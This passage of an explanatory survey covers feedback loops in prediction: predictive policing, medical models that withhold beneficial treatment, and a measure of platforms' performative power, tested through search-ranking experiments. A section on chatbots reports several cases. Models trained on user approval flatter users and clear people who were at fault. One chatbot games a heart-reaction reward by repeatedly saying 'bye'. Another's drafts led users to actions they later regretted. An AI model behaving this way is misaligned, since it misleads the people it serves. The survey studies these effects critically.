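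Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on data from Oakland, California. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents (609) to a randomly chosen district with 7. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first district. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first district.

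Residents' reports of crime dampen the loop, because residents can report a crime wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the crimes officers discover in districts they patrol more often. If district A receives 90% of the patrols and district B receives 10%, the department discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. If crime is equal, officers discover nine times as many crimes in A, but the department keeps only 10% of those and 90% of the ones in B, so both districts add the same number to the records. The department can do this without changing the software. Ensign and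 colleagues tested the method in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. Over 300 simulated runs of a year each, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the right split, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it.

The filter corrects only for where officers go. If they record offences in area A that they would ignore in area B, the filtered data will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime does not track true crime, and cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

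### Medical models that stay accurate while patients die

The loop in the policing model distorts the records but leaves crime unchanged, whereas a medical prediction can change whether a patient lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited most from the treatment.

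A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the first group still survive, but only 30 of the second do. Using the model therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

Researchers most often check a model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk. The standard measure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, with ties counted as half. Here it rises from 0.60 before deployment to 0.70 afterwards, because the survival gap between the groups has doubled and tumour growth now predicts death better. A centre that monitored only this figure would think the model had improved.

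The model would fail a calibration check, because it predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a model that saved lives would also fail. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if using it doesn't affect outcomes, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because the treatments they change have no effect. Survival below the predicted rate suggests harm, but sicker patients or other changes in care could also lower survival.

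When a model drifts, the common advice is to update it. Here, an updated model would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would match the new records perfectly, and the centre would go on withholding treatment. The model would then be performatively stable, like the bank's forecast of 20% defaults.

In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose discrimination (their ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients) rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they do not show how many models in hospitals cause this kind of harm. To find out, the researchers recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

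### Chatbots trained on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the updated model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

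OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later, more cautious account, the company said that several changes, including the ratings, probably combined to weaken the reward that had kept flattery in check. The incident therefore does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that an A/B test that measures approval cannot detect a harm that users approve of.

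*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a cleaner experiment at Meta. Users of its chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much this reward counted. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so this version also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

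This chatbot learned what users already reacted to, and the experiment does not show that it changed the users. The experiment also covers only the step from old reactions to a new chatbot. The feedback loop would close if Meta trained the next reward model on the heart reactions users gave to this chatbot's goodbyes.

If only some users reward flattery, a chatbot could flatter just them or become more flattering to everyone. Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted only the susceptible users, but it could see hints about each user's character. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that could not tell users apart so easily. They trained a small open model on conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether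 they were at fault in a dispute and other members give a verdict.

For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared people whom the forum had judged at fault 3 to 4 points more often. Asking for honesty made little difference: the rate of false reassurance rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. The model distinguished people at fault from others as well as before, but its threshold for siding with anyone had dropped. When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model mostly adjusted its verdicts to that goal instead. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with most others at fault. Standard tests for flattery did not detect the lower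 threshold.

A sampling loop could make this worse. If people who want candour stop using such a chatbot, a larger share of its users will be people who want validation, and the next round of training will make it even more validating. Zhang and colleagues kept the mix of users fixed within each training run, so they did not test this.

Flattery in language models also has sources other than user ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even the base models, which had not been trained on feedback, shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt endorsed it, and shifted more if the endorsement came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but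 appeared in every later version, including those trained on example answers but not yet on feedback. Training on approval can strengthen these tendencies, but it did not create all of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis that assumes unlimited data, traces the amplification to people's preferences themselves. On that account, a reward model that captured those preferences more accurately would not remove it.

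Evidence from real conversations suggests that ratings can reward harmful advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and later regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared could not have reflected that regret. The study is observational and does not show that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

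### Loops that weaken or cancel predictions

Feedback loops do not always amplify errors. In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, when districts have equal crime rates, an early imbalance in patrols on average neither grows nor shrinks. If patrols also deterred crime, officers would find less of it in the districts they visited most, which would push the patrols back towards balance.

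Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and found that the effect of a feedback loop depends on its type. In one simulation, the platform began by underestimating the second group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error disappeared as the platform updated its records with users' actual clicks, a process called a feature loop. In another simulation, users who did not receive the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. This sampling loop cut the second group from 504 users to 89 before the numbers settled.

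People can also learn to discount what a system tells them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them. They soon notice constant flattery and grow sceptical, but subtler flattery can still draw them into false beliefs.

Fybish and Susnjak use hospital readmission scores as an example of self-negating predictions, and these scores cause problems when the hospital retrains the model. Suppose 40% of a group of heart patients would normally return within a month. The hospital phones every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%, and the calls reduce this group's returns to 15%. A model trained on the new records rates the group as low-risk, so the hospital stops calling and returns rise to 40% again. The next model flags the group again, so whether these patients get calls depends on which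 model is in use. The retraining theorem does not rule out this cycle, because care changes abruptly at the 30% threshold. Combining equal numbers of old and new records would not help, because the resulting estimate of 27.5% is still below the threshold.

Even without retraining, the hospital could scrap the original model because an audit found it inaccurate, a mistake Van Amsterdam and colleagues also warn about.

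The hospital can avoid both errors by recording who received a call and training the model to predict what would happen without one. But if it calls every high-risk patient, its new records will contain no high-risk patients who went without a call. It will then have to either rely on records from before the programme, which become less relevant as patients and treatments change, or randomly select a few high-risk patients not to call.

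## What performative power is and what it depends on

Knowing that a lender or a hospital changes people's lives through its predictions does not show how far it could move them by choosing a different system. Hardt and colleagues proposed a number for this. An operator's performative power is the largest average change in participants that it could cause by changing its system:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every u in U

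U is the set of participants, and F is the action set, the changes that count as available to the operator. The data on participant u are z(u) under the present system and z_f(u) if the operator takes action f. The distance, dist, measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The supremum, sup, is the largest average effect of any action in F, or the limit that the averages approach if no action reaches it.

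P is a causal quantity that investigators have to estimate, because nobody can observe the same person under both systems at once. It includes only behavior that the operator can change. If viewers would watch a channel wherever the platform placed it, the ranking has no power over them, however many hours they watch.

### Participants, data, distance and actions

An investigator has to define each part of the formula. On a video platform, the participants could be viewers or video creators. If the concern is that viewers watch too much radical content, the data could be the hours each viewer spends on it, and the distance could be the difference in hours. If the concern is the platform's influence over creators, the data could be the length, type and description of their videos. The distance could then reflect how much of a burden it is for creators to change their videos, or how much the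 changes matter to viewers.

The action set might contain every ranking the platform could build or only small adjustments to the current one. Adding actions can raise the power but never lower it, because P is the largest effect in the set. Hardt and colleagues consider actions at a single point in time, so the investigator must also decide how long afterwards to collect data. A change in viewers' tastes that takes two years will not appear in a week of viewing figures.

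In the lender example, the participants are all its borrowers. A borrower's data are 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and the distance between two outcomes is the absolute difference between their values. The lender currently forecasts 60%, and 60% of borrowers default, but it may announce any forecast it likes. Announcing 100% would raise the default rate to 80%, changing the outcome for 20% of borrowers. Announcing 0% would lower the rate to 30%, changing the outcome for 30% of borrowers. No other forecast would change more outcomes, so P = 0.3.

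This calculation assumes that a lower interest rate never causes a default. If it did for some borrowers, their defaults would partly offset the defaults it prevented in the overall default rate. The formula counts both kinds of change, so P would be above 0.3.

The formula also doesn't account for the direction in which people are moved. The lender's power of 0.3 comes from the forecast that would halve defaults, but a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to announce that forecast. It would instead push the default rate towards 100%, and it can move only 20% of its borrowers in that direction.

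Power also depends on reach. If ten identical lenders split a market's borrowers at random and one lender changes its forecast, nine-tenths of the borrowers are unaffected. That lender's power is 0.3 over its own borrowers but only 0.03 over the whole market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the general rule that power over a large population is at least the power over a part of it, multiplied by that part's share of the whole. To have much power over everyone, an operator therefore needs both a strong effect on the people it reaches and a large share of the population.

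### A limit on the gains from steering

An operator that cannot change people can reduce its error only by learning. Hardt and colleagues extend this observation to operators with a little power. Let θ_SL be the model that best fits the data from some past deployment (SL stands for supervised learning), and let θ_PO be the performatively optimal model. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit of distance. If P is zero, the model that fits the old data best is also optimal after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare an operator without power to a price taker (a firm too small to affect the market price) and an operator with power to a price maker.

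The proof bounds how far the data can shift. The data shift if the operator replaces the old model with θ_SL, and they would shift by a different amount if it deployed θ_PO instead. Each deployment produces data within P of the present data, so any two deployments produce data at most 2P apart. The loss changes by at most L for each unit of shift, so two shifts of at most 2P each change the loss by at most 4LP.

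The bound is very loose for the lender. One borrower's outcome can change the squared error by at most 1, so L = 1 and the bound allows a gain of up to 1.2. The actual gain from announcing 100% instead of 60% is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The limit of 1.2 is uninformative here because the squared error of a probability forecast can never exceed 1.

Much of the slack arises because the bound also covers cases unlike this one. If the lender's records come from its present forecast, each shift is at most P and the limit falls to 0.6. The lender at 60% is already using its best-fitting forecast, so only the move to 100% matters. That move changes the outcomes of 20% of borrowers, so the limit falls to 0.2. Part of the remaining gap arises because L is set for the worst case, where every changed outcome alters the lender's loss by the full 1.

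An operator may have considerable power and gain nothing from it. If the borrowers' starting risk were 25%, the lender's loss would be 0.25 whatever forecast it announced. Yet by changing its forecast from 50%, it could still raise or lower the default rate by 25 percentage points. The inequality therefore implies that low power rules out large gains from steering, but not that high power produces them.

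The inequality also holds only if the action set includes every model the operator could deploy and the data include everything that affects its loss. An investigator who measures the effect of one small change to a ranking learns something about the platform's power, but cannot use that figure in the inequality to calculate a limit on the platform's gains. The proof works for lost profit as well as for inaccuracy, as long as profit changes at a limited rate with people's data.

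### How far people will go to be accepted

The lender's borrowers respond to its forecast because the interest rate leaves them no choice. In strategic classification, people know the rule a classifier uses and decide whether to respond. They change their features if acceptance is worth at least as much to them as the money or effort the change takes. Hardt and colleagues use this model to study where performative power comes from.

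Suppose a video platform promotes every channel that streams for at least ten hours a week. Promotion is worth $300 a week to a creator, and each hour more or less than they would otherwise stream costs them $100. If creators had no other platform, they would add up to three hours a week to qualify. But if they could earn $100 a week on a rival site instead, promotion would be worth only $200 more, and they would add at most two hours.

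This difference between the value of a service and the value of the best alternative is its surplus, S. Hardt and colleagues prove that

P ≤ 2KS

where K is the largest change in the data, measured by the chosen distance, that participants can make for each dollar they spend. On this platform a dollar buys a hundredth of an hour, so the limit is four hours. The factor of 2 allows for creators who have already moved two hours away from their natural schedule in one direction and could end up two hours away in the other. A service that is no better than the alternatives has no surplus, so it has no power, even if it is a monopoly.

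With a single rule for everyone, the platform's power may be far below this limit. Suppose creators' natural schedules are spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours a week, and those between 8 and 10 hours now stream for 10. If the platform raises the bar to 12, these creators give up on promotion and cut back by an hour on average. Those with natural schedules between 10 and 12 hours add an hour on average. The other 80% carry on as before, so the average change, counting both increases and decreases, is 0.2 hours. No other single bar would produce a larger one.

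Personalisation removes this restriction. If the platform can set each creator a separate target, it can place every target two hours from that creator's natural schedule, which is as far as anyone will go. Every creator then moves by at least two hours, and the average change is 2.1 hours, more than ten times what a single bar can achieve. Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform always reaches the highest power that participants' budgets allow if it can identify each person by a feature that the person cannot change and can use any rule. To find the best rule, the platform would also have to know how burdensome each person would find each change.

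All these results assume that people know the rule and calculate correctly. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) calls full knowledge of the classifier a common assumption in this literature and makes it too, in a model where users cannot change their data but can choose which services to use and how much. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several problems with assuming perfect rationality. It produces sudden jumps that often do not match observed behaviour. In the example, a creator with a natural schedule of 8 hours adds two hours, while one with 7.9 adds none. There can also be no stable model if even a small share of people do not respond strategically.

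The idea that people will put up with more from a service they value more doesn't depend on people calculating perfectly, but the exact limit of 2KS does. Creators who overestimate what promotion will bring them may spend more than the surplus, which would take the platform's power above that limit.

### Competitors and cartels

Competition reduces performative power, but the size of the reduction depends on whether people can leave. Hardt and colleagues analyse two kinds of market and get very different results.

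In one setting, participants choose among the firms at random and do not switch. Each firm makes its own predictions, but its loss covers everyone in the market, as if all the lenders were trying to match the records of a single credit bureau. The market is in equilibrium when no firm can reduce its loss by changing only its own model. With the borrowers from the example, two lenders would each announce a forecast of 70%, and ten would each announce about 61%. As the number of lenders grows, the forecast approaches the stable forecast of 60%, because each lender controls a smaller share of the data that determine its loss.

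If the ten lenders collude, their powers add up to 0.3 again, and all of them will announce 100%, as a monopolist would. Hardt and colleagues mention that common ownership, in which a few large investors hold shares in many competing firms, could lead to the same outcome, possibly without an explicit agreement. The result assumes that all the firms have the same loss function and equal shares of the participants.

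The benefit of competition in this market depends heavily on the shared records. If each lender's loss covered only its own borrowers, and those borrowers stayed whatever it announced, each lender would have a monopoly over its tenth of the market, and all ten would announce 100% without colluding. Dividing captive borrowers among more lenders reduces each lender's power over the market but does not protect any borrower.

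In the other market, people can switch freely. Two firms offer the same service, and everyone chooses the one with the lower bar for acceptance because it leaves them better off. If the bars are equal, they choose at random. A firm earns a fixed amount for each suitable person it accepts and loses the same amount for each unsuitable one. While both firms are making a profit, either can lower its bar slightly and take all the other's customers. This undercutting stops only when half the people they accept are suitable, so that neither firm makes a profit.

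At this equilibrium, each firm's performative power is zero. If one firm raises its bar, everyone moves to the other firm, where the bar is the same as before, so nobody's behaviour changes. If a firm lowers its bar, it attracts everyone and changes what many of them do, but it loses money. Hardt and colleagues exclude loss-making models from the action set, so lowering the bar does not count. The result parallels the Bertrand model of price competition, in which two firms selling identical goods are enough to drive profits to zero.

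This restriction matters because a firm with large reserves can run at a loss for years, and its power is no longer zero if the action set includes loss-making models. The theorem also requires services that are perfect substitutes and a single feature that everyone can change at a continuous cost. It describes only the equilibrium in which both firms set the same bar, and real markets may not reach it. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), a model of classifiers competing for users, the equilibrium firms reach can depend on their initial classifiers and the order in which they adjust them.

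Even when each firm has zero power, the two together still shape what people do. Participants work to reach the bar that both firms set, and neither firm can change that bar alone without losing its customers or its money.

Competition does not ensure that users get the best predictions either. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three providers compete for users. Of these users, 60% need the answer "yes" and 40% need "no". At first, the providers know nothing about individual users, and two answer "yes" while one answers "no", so every user can find a provider that is right. Better data then let the providers distinguish two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of users need "yes". All three providers now answer "yes" to that group, so its members who need "no", 10% of all users, can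 no longer find a provider that is right. Users as a whole are worse off, even though each provider alone could now make fewer errors than before.

### Market share, prices, persuasion and manipulation

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Merger guidelines set thresholds for this index above which a merger draws scrutiny, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains and industrial policy. The study also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because shares can become concentrated when efficient firms win customers. The examples above show that the index and performative power can differ widely.

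| Market | Concentration index | Performative power |
|---|---|---|
| One lender | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Two lenders whose borrowers cannot switch | 5,000 | 0.15 each |
| Two interchangeable platforms at equilibrium | 5,000 | 0 each |
| Ten lenders whose borrowers cannot switch | 1,000 | 0.03 each |
| Ten colluding lenders | 1,000 | 0.3 together |

Firms in two markets with an index of 5,000 can therefore have quite different amounts of power, and collusion restores a monopolist's power without changing the index. Market shares are also hard to interpret on digital platforms because accounts are usually free to open and many are inactive.

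The Lerner index measures the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) as a share of the price. It cannot be calculated for viewers who pay nothing, because that would mean dividing by zero. Hardt and colleagues see a deeper problem in choosing a competitive market for comparison, and quote the economist Jacques Crémer: "We have lost the competitive benchmark." Measuring performative power does not require this benchmark, because the comparison is between the present system and others the same operator could deploy.

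They also argue that measuring performative power doesn't require investigators to define the market. If a regulator overlooks a competitor, it will overestimate the platform's market share. But an experiment on the platform's users will still reflect the competitor's influence, because users who have somewhere else to go will respond differently. This advantage is real but limited, because the investigator still has to choose the participants, which raises much the same question as defining a market.

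Performative power also differs from persuasion, which changes what people believe and is only one way of exercising power. An investigator can measure persuasion from data on people's opinions. But an operator can also change opinions and behaviour without making any argument itself. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models users who want to act in line with one another and learn what others are like from their posts. The platform decides only who sees which posts. Users give more weight to a post with a larger audience because it tells them more about what others will do, so the platform can control behaviour by controlling visibility.

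Performative power measures how much an operator can influence people, whether or not it manipulates them. A navigation service that gives honest directions to millions of drivers has great power over traffic, while a fraudulent website with ten visitors has almost none. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies institutions that disclose one model and use another to make decisions. The video platform could do this by announcing a threshold of 12 hours while promoting every channel with 10, which would lead some creators to add hours they did not need. Such deception counts towards the platform's measured power only if the action set includes announcing one rule and applying another.

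In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen uses the term for the influence of scientific models and predictions. He compares outcomes with what would have happened if nobody had issued a prediction, and defines power as the total deviation from that baseline over the whole range of possible predictions. If the lender's borrowers would have defaulted at a rate of 30% without any forecast, its power on this measure is 0.25, whatever it currently forecasts. On Hardt and colleagues' measure, the lender's power depends on its current forecast. It is 0.3 at a forecast of 60% but 0.5 at a forecast of 0% or 100%, because from either end the lender can move borrowers across the whole range.

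Researchers can measure how much effect a system has already had by comparing outcomes under it with what would happen without a prediction. To study what the operator could do next, they can use the present system as the baseline. This is often easier to test, because the present system is running and a world without it may be hard to reconstruct.

Van Basshuysen traces power to three sources: how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it is relevant to their decisions. All three are necessary. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will surge will change little if it reaches only people who would never buy any. Acceptance matters less when an operator can act on people directly. The lender's borrowers, for example, pay the higher rate whether or not they believe the forecast.

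Van Basshuysen also argues that great power becomes a problem when it exceeds the quality of the science behind it, and is not bad in itself. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national output, and governments cited the finding to justify spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method. By then other economists had published similar results, which probably added to the finding's influence. An index based on any one paper's readership would not have measured the papers' combined influence, just as each colluding lender's market share does not measure what the ten can do together.

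### Objections to the measure

One objection is that investigators can get almost any number by choosing the sets and the distance. The lender's power is 0.3 if it can issue any forecast and the participants are only its own borrowers. It falls to 0.03 if the participants are the borrowers of all ten lenders in the market, and to 0.05 if they are only its own borrowers but it can change its forecast by at most 10 percentage points. If the investigator measures distance in dollars of unpaid debt, the lender's power could be in the thousands.

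The choice of units does not affect the bound on steering, because L changes in the opposite direction to P and the product LP stays the same. The other choices matter more. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, accept that performative power is "a family of definitions" and that each application gives it a specific meaning. They applied it to online search with an antitrust case against Google in mind, and that case determined most of the choices. The participants were search queries, the actions were modest rearrangements of the results page, and the outcome was whether the user clicked on the result that normally came first. The effect of any single action is a lower bound on P, so an investigator who tests a few realistic changes does not overstate the operator's power over the full set of actions.

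This reply works well when there is a specific complaint. It helps less when a regulator wants to compare a search engine with a lender, or to set a level of power above which firms have extra duties, because figures for different kinds of firm have no common scale. Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of sets open and present the measure as a way to flag markets for further investigation. Because a measured effect is only a lower bound on an operator's power, a large one shows that the operator is powerful, but a small one does not show that it is weak. An action that nobody tested might have a much larger effect.

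Another objection is that an average can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a change to a recommender leads 1% of viewers to watch ten more hours a week and does not affect the rest. The average change is six minutes a week, the same as if every viewer had watched six minutes more. Hardt and colleagues mention that the definition could be extended to effects that differ between people, but they do not develop this.

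Investigators can instead measure the operator's power over only a group they are worried about, such as teenagers or people with a gambling problem. But they have to know in advance which group to look at. The action that most affects all participants on average may also differ from the one that most affects the vulnerable group, so a study designed around the first may never test the second.

*Push and Pull* (2024) proposes measures that keep more of this detail. They compare the value a platform delivers with the most it could technically deliver, separately for users and for those who want users' attention. Each interaction gives one pair of values, so analysts can examine how the values vary and whether some groups fare worse than others. But value is harder to observe than clicks or hours, and performative power is appealing partly because it can be measured with data of that kind.

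Even a complete distribution of effects would not show how serious they are. Fybish and Susnjak therefore assess systems on separate scales for how strongly a model changes the data and how good or bad the consequences are. A hospital model that alters the care of one patient in a thousand would score low on the first scale, but the consequences could be fatal. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm, and say that inferring one from the other requires further argument.

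A high value of P also does not show what the operator intends, because the formula leaves out the operator's objective. P can be equally high for a platform that plans to exploit its viewers, one that steers them by accident and one that has never used its power. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage, because outsiders can measure power without knowing what the firm wants or what its users value. Krueger and colleagues' experiments support them, since their algorithms learned to steer without anyone intending it, and investigators who looked only for intent would have missed it.

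The measure can also apply to past conduct. If the action set contains only the change a firm actually made, or its reversal, the result is the effect of that change rather than a general capacity. But two firms that made the same change would get the same figure, even if one had tested it for months to divert customers from a rival and the other had introduced it to fix a bug. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as internal emails, records of A/B tests, or the targets managers set for engineers.

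## Measuring the power to steer in online search

Nobody outside Google can test every results page that Google could deploy. But performative power is the largest effect of any available action, so testing one page gives a lower bound. If one rearrangement of the results changes what people click on in a fifth of searches, Google's performative power is at least 0.2.

### Swapping two items

Hardt and colleagues turned this observation into a method for any platform that displays items in ordered slots. Suppose a video platform scores every video for every viewer and puts the highest-scoring one first. The action set contains every change to the scores no larger than the widest gap between any viewer's top two videos. One such change swaps the top two videos for all viewers. If viewers choose their top video 30% of the time when it is in the first slot and 20% of the time when it is in the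 second, the platform's power is at least 0.1. The full effect may be larger, because other videos gain the choices this one loses, but the investigator only has to measure the one video.

In practice, an investigator swaps the videos for some viewers and not for others. The result applies to a swap for everyone only if there is no interference, meaning that what the platform shows one viewer does not affect what others choose. This is plausible when people search for a plumber but less so for videos that friends recommend to each other, because a video demoted for everyone also loses the viewers who would have heard about it from someone else.

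Hardt and colleagues took their first estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The study compared ads that narrowly won the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Ads with higher scores get higher slots, so comparing all the ads in two slots would mix the effect of position with the effect of better ads. The first slot brought 4.8 more clicks per thousand impressions (displays of an ad). Ads in the second slot received about 23 clicks per thousand impressions, so the increase was 21%.

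The performative power is therefore at least 0.0048. The number is small mainly because few people click on ads in either slot. Hardt and colleagues base their claim that the firm's influence is substantial on the 21% instead. The estimate comes from near-ties between ads, so applying it to all searches requires assuming that position matters about as much when one ad is clearly better.

### The Powermeter experiment

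Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Google's ordinary search results without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged the page on the user's own computer. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page as it loaded, chose an arrangement at random, moved or hid items to match, and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The extension stored its choice so that a participant who reloaded the page or repeated the search saw the same order. It recorded the position and type of each item clicked, but not the search terms or the sites visited.

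On Google, the researchers left some search pages unchanged as a control and made one of six changes to the rest. Three of the changes swapped two ordinary results: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The fourth hid the shopping box, a panel of product offers, and the fifth hid both the box and the ads at the top. The sixth did the same as the fifth and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected little data, they used only the first swap.

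The 85 participants made 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. Of the remaining 45,625 clicks, 98.9% were on Google.

When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, its click rate fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effects of ads and shopping boxes from the 3.2% of cases in which Google would normally have displayed a box. They compared the normal page with a baseline page that hid the ads and boxes.

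| Change to the page | Searches | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|---|
| Move it down one place | All on Google | 44% |
| Move it down two places | All on Google | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | With a box | 23% |
| Add ads and a box | With a box | 44% |
| Move it down one place and add a box | With a box | 53% |
| Move it down one place and add ads and a box | With a box | 66% |

The two-place drop implies that Google's performative power over these participants' searches was at least 0.27. The true figure could be higher even for this one change, because the click rate is an average, and gains on some searches may have offset losses on others.

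These estimates depend on a version of the no-interference assumption. Because each participant contributed hundreds of clicks under different arrangements, a rearranged page must not affect how the same person treats later pages. Participants who noticed the results getting worse might have started scrolling further down. A Bing experiment in the European Commission's Google Shopping investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and people in a trial run gave no sign of noticing them.

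Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by past clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it already had, which makes each order close to performatively stable. But Google's top result drew more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when the extension moved them there, so Google's order was not arbitrary.

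### From clicks to a rival's traffic

A search engine's power over a business also depends on how many of that business's visitors come from search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical comparison-shopping site that competes with Google's own shopping service.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's visits that come through Google | 0.8 | Assumed, though the Commission's decision reports shares of up to 82% |
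| Share of those visits made while the site is among the top two results | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Clicks lost from first place | 0.66 | Measured, on searches with a shopping box |
| Adjustment because the loss from second place may be a fifth smaller | 0.8 | Assumed |

Multiplying the four inputs, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, gives about 0.30, so Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. Only one of the inputs comes from the experiment, and it is the largest effect the researchers measured. If the site received half its visits through Google instead of 80%, the estimate would be 18%.

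The 30% figure is pushed down by applying the smaller second-place effect to first place as well, and by leaving out any influence Google has over visits from lower positions. Another simplification pushes it up, because some people who miss the link on Google would still type in the site's address or find it elsewhere. The figure is best read as a worked example of how an investigator could combine an experiment with a company's traffic records.

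### Volunteers, clicks and short tests

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so they may not search as the general public does. The finding has independent support from the Commission's decision, which reported a loss of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The effect looked even larger on Bing than on Google, but the Bing estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only about 600 searches.

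Platforms can run far larger tests than a regulator that has to recruit volunteers, so they can measure their own power far more precisely. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) uses a 66-day experiment in which a platform randomly varied the number of ads on its search pages, from one to six, for more than five million users.

Powermeter also measured only users' immediate reactions. No website owner could have noticed that 85 people were seeing their site one place lower, so none responded. If Google demoted a site for everyone, its owner might buy ads to regain visitors, or lose so much income that they stopped producing anything useful. Users might also learn over time that the best result was no longer at the top.

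Clicks are also an incomplete measure of what happens to users, because some people find the answer on the results page and leave without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) covers 12 experiments that a search operator ran on its own pages. In one of them, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced the estimated number of people who left satisfied without clicking, with no significant improvement overall.

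### What past records can reveal

A search engine's ordinary logs cannot replace experiments like these. If Google always puts the same site first for a given search and 43% of people click on it, the log does not show how many of them clicked because it was the best answer and how many because it was at the top.

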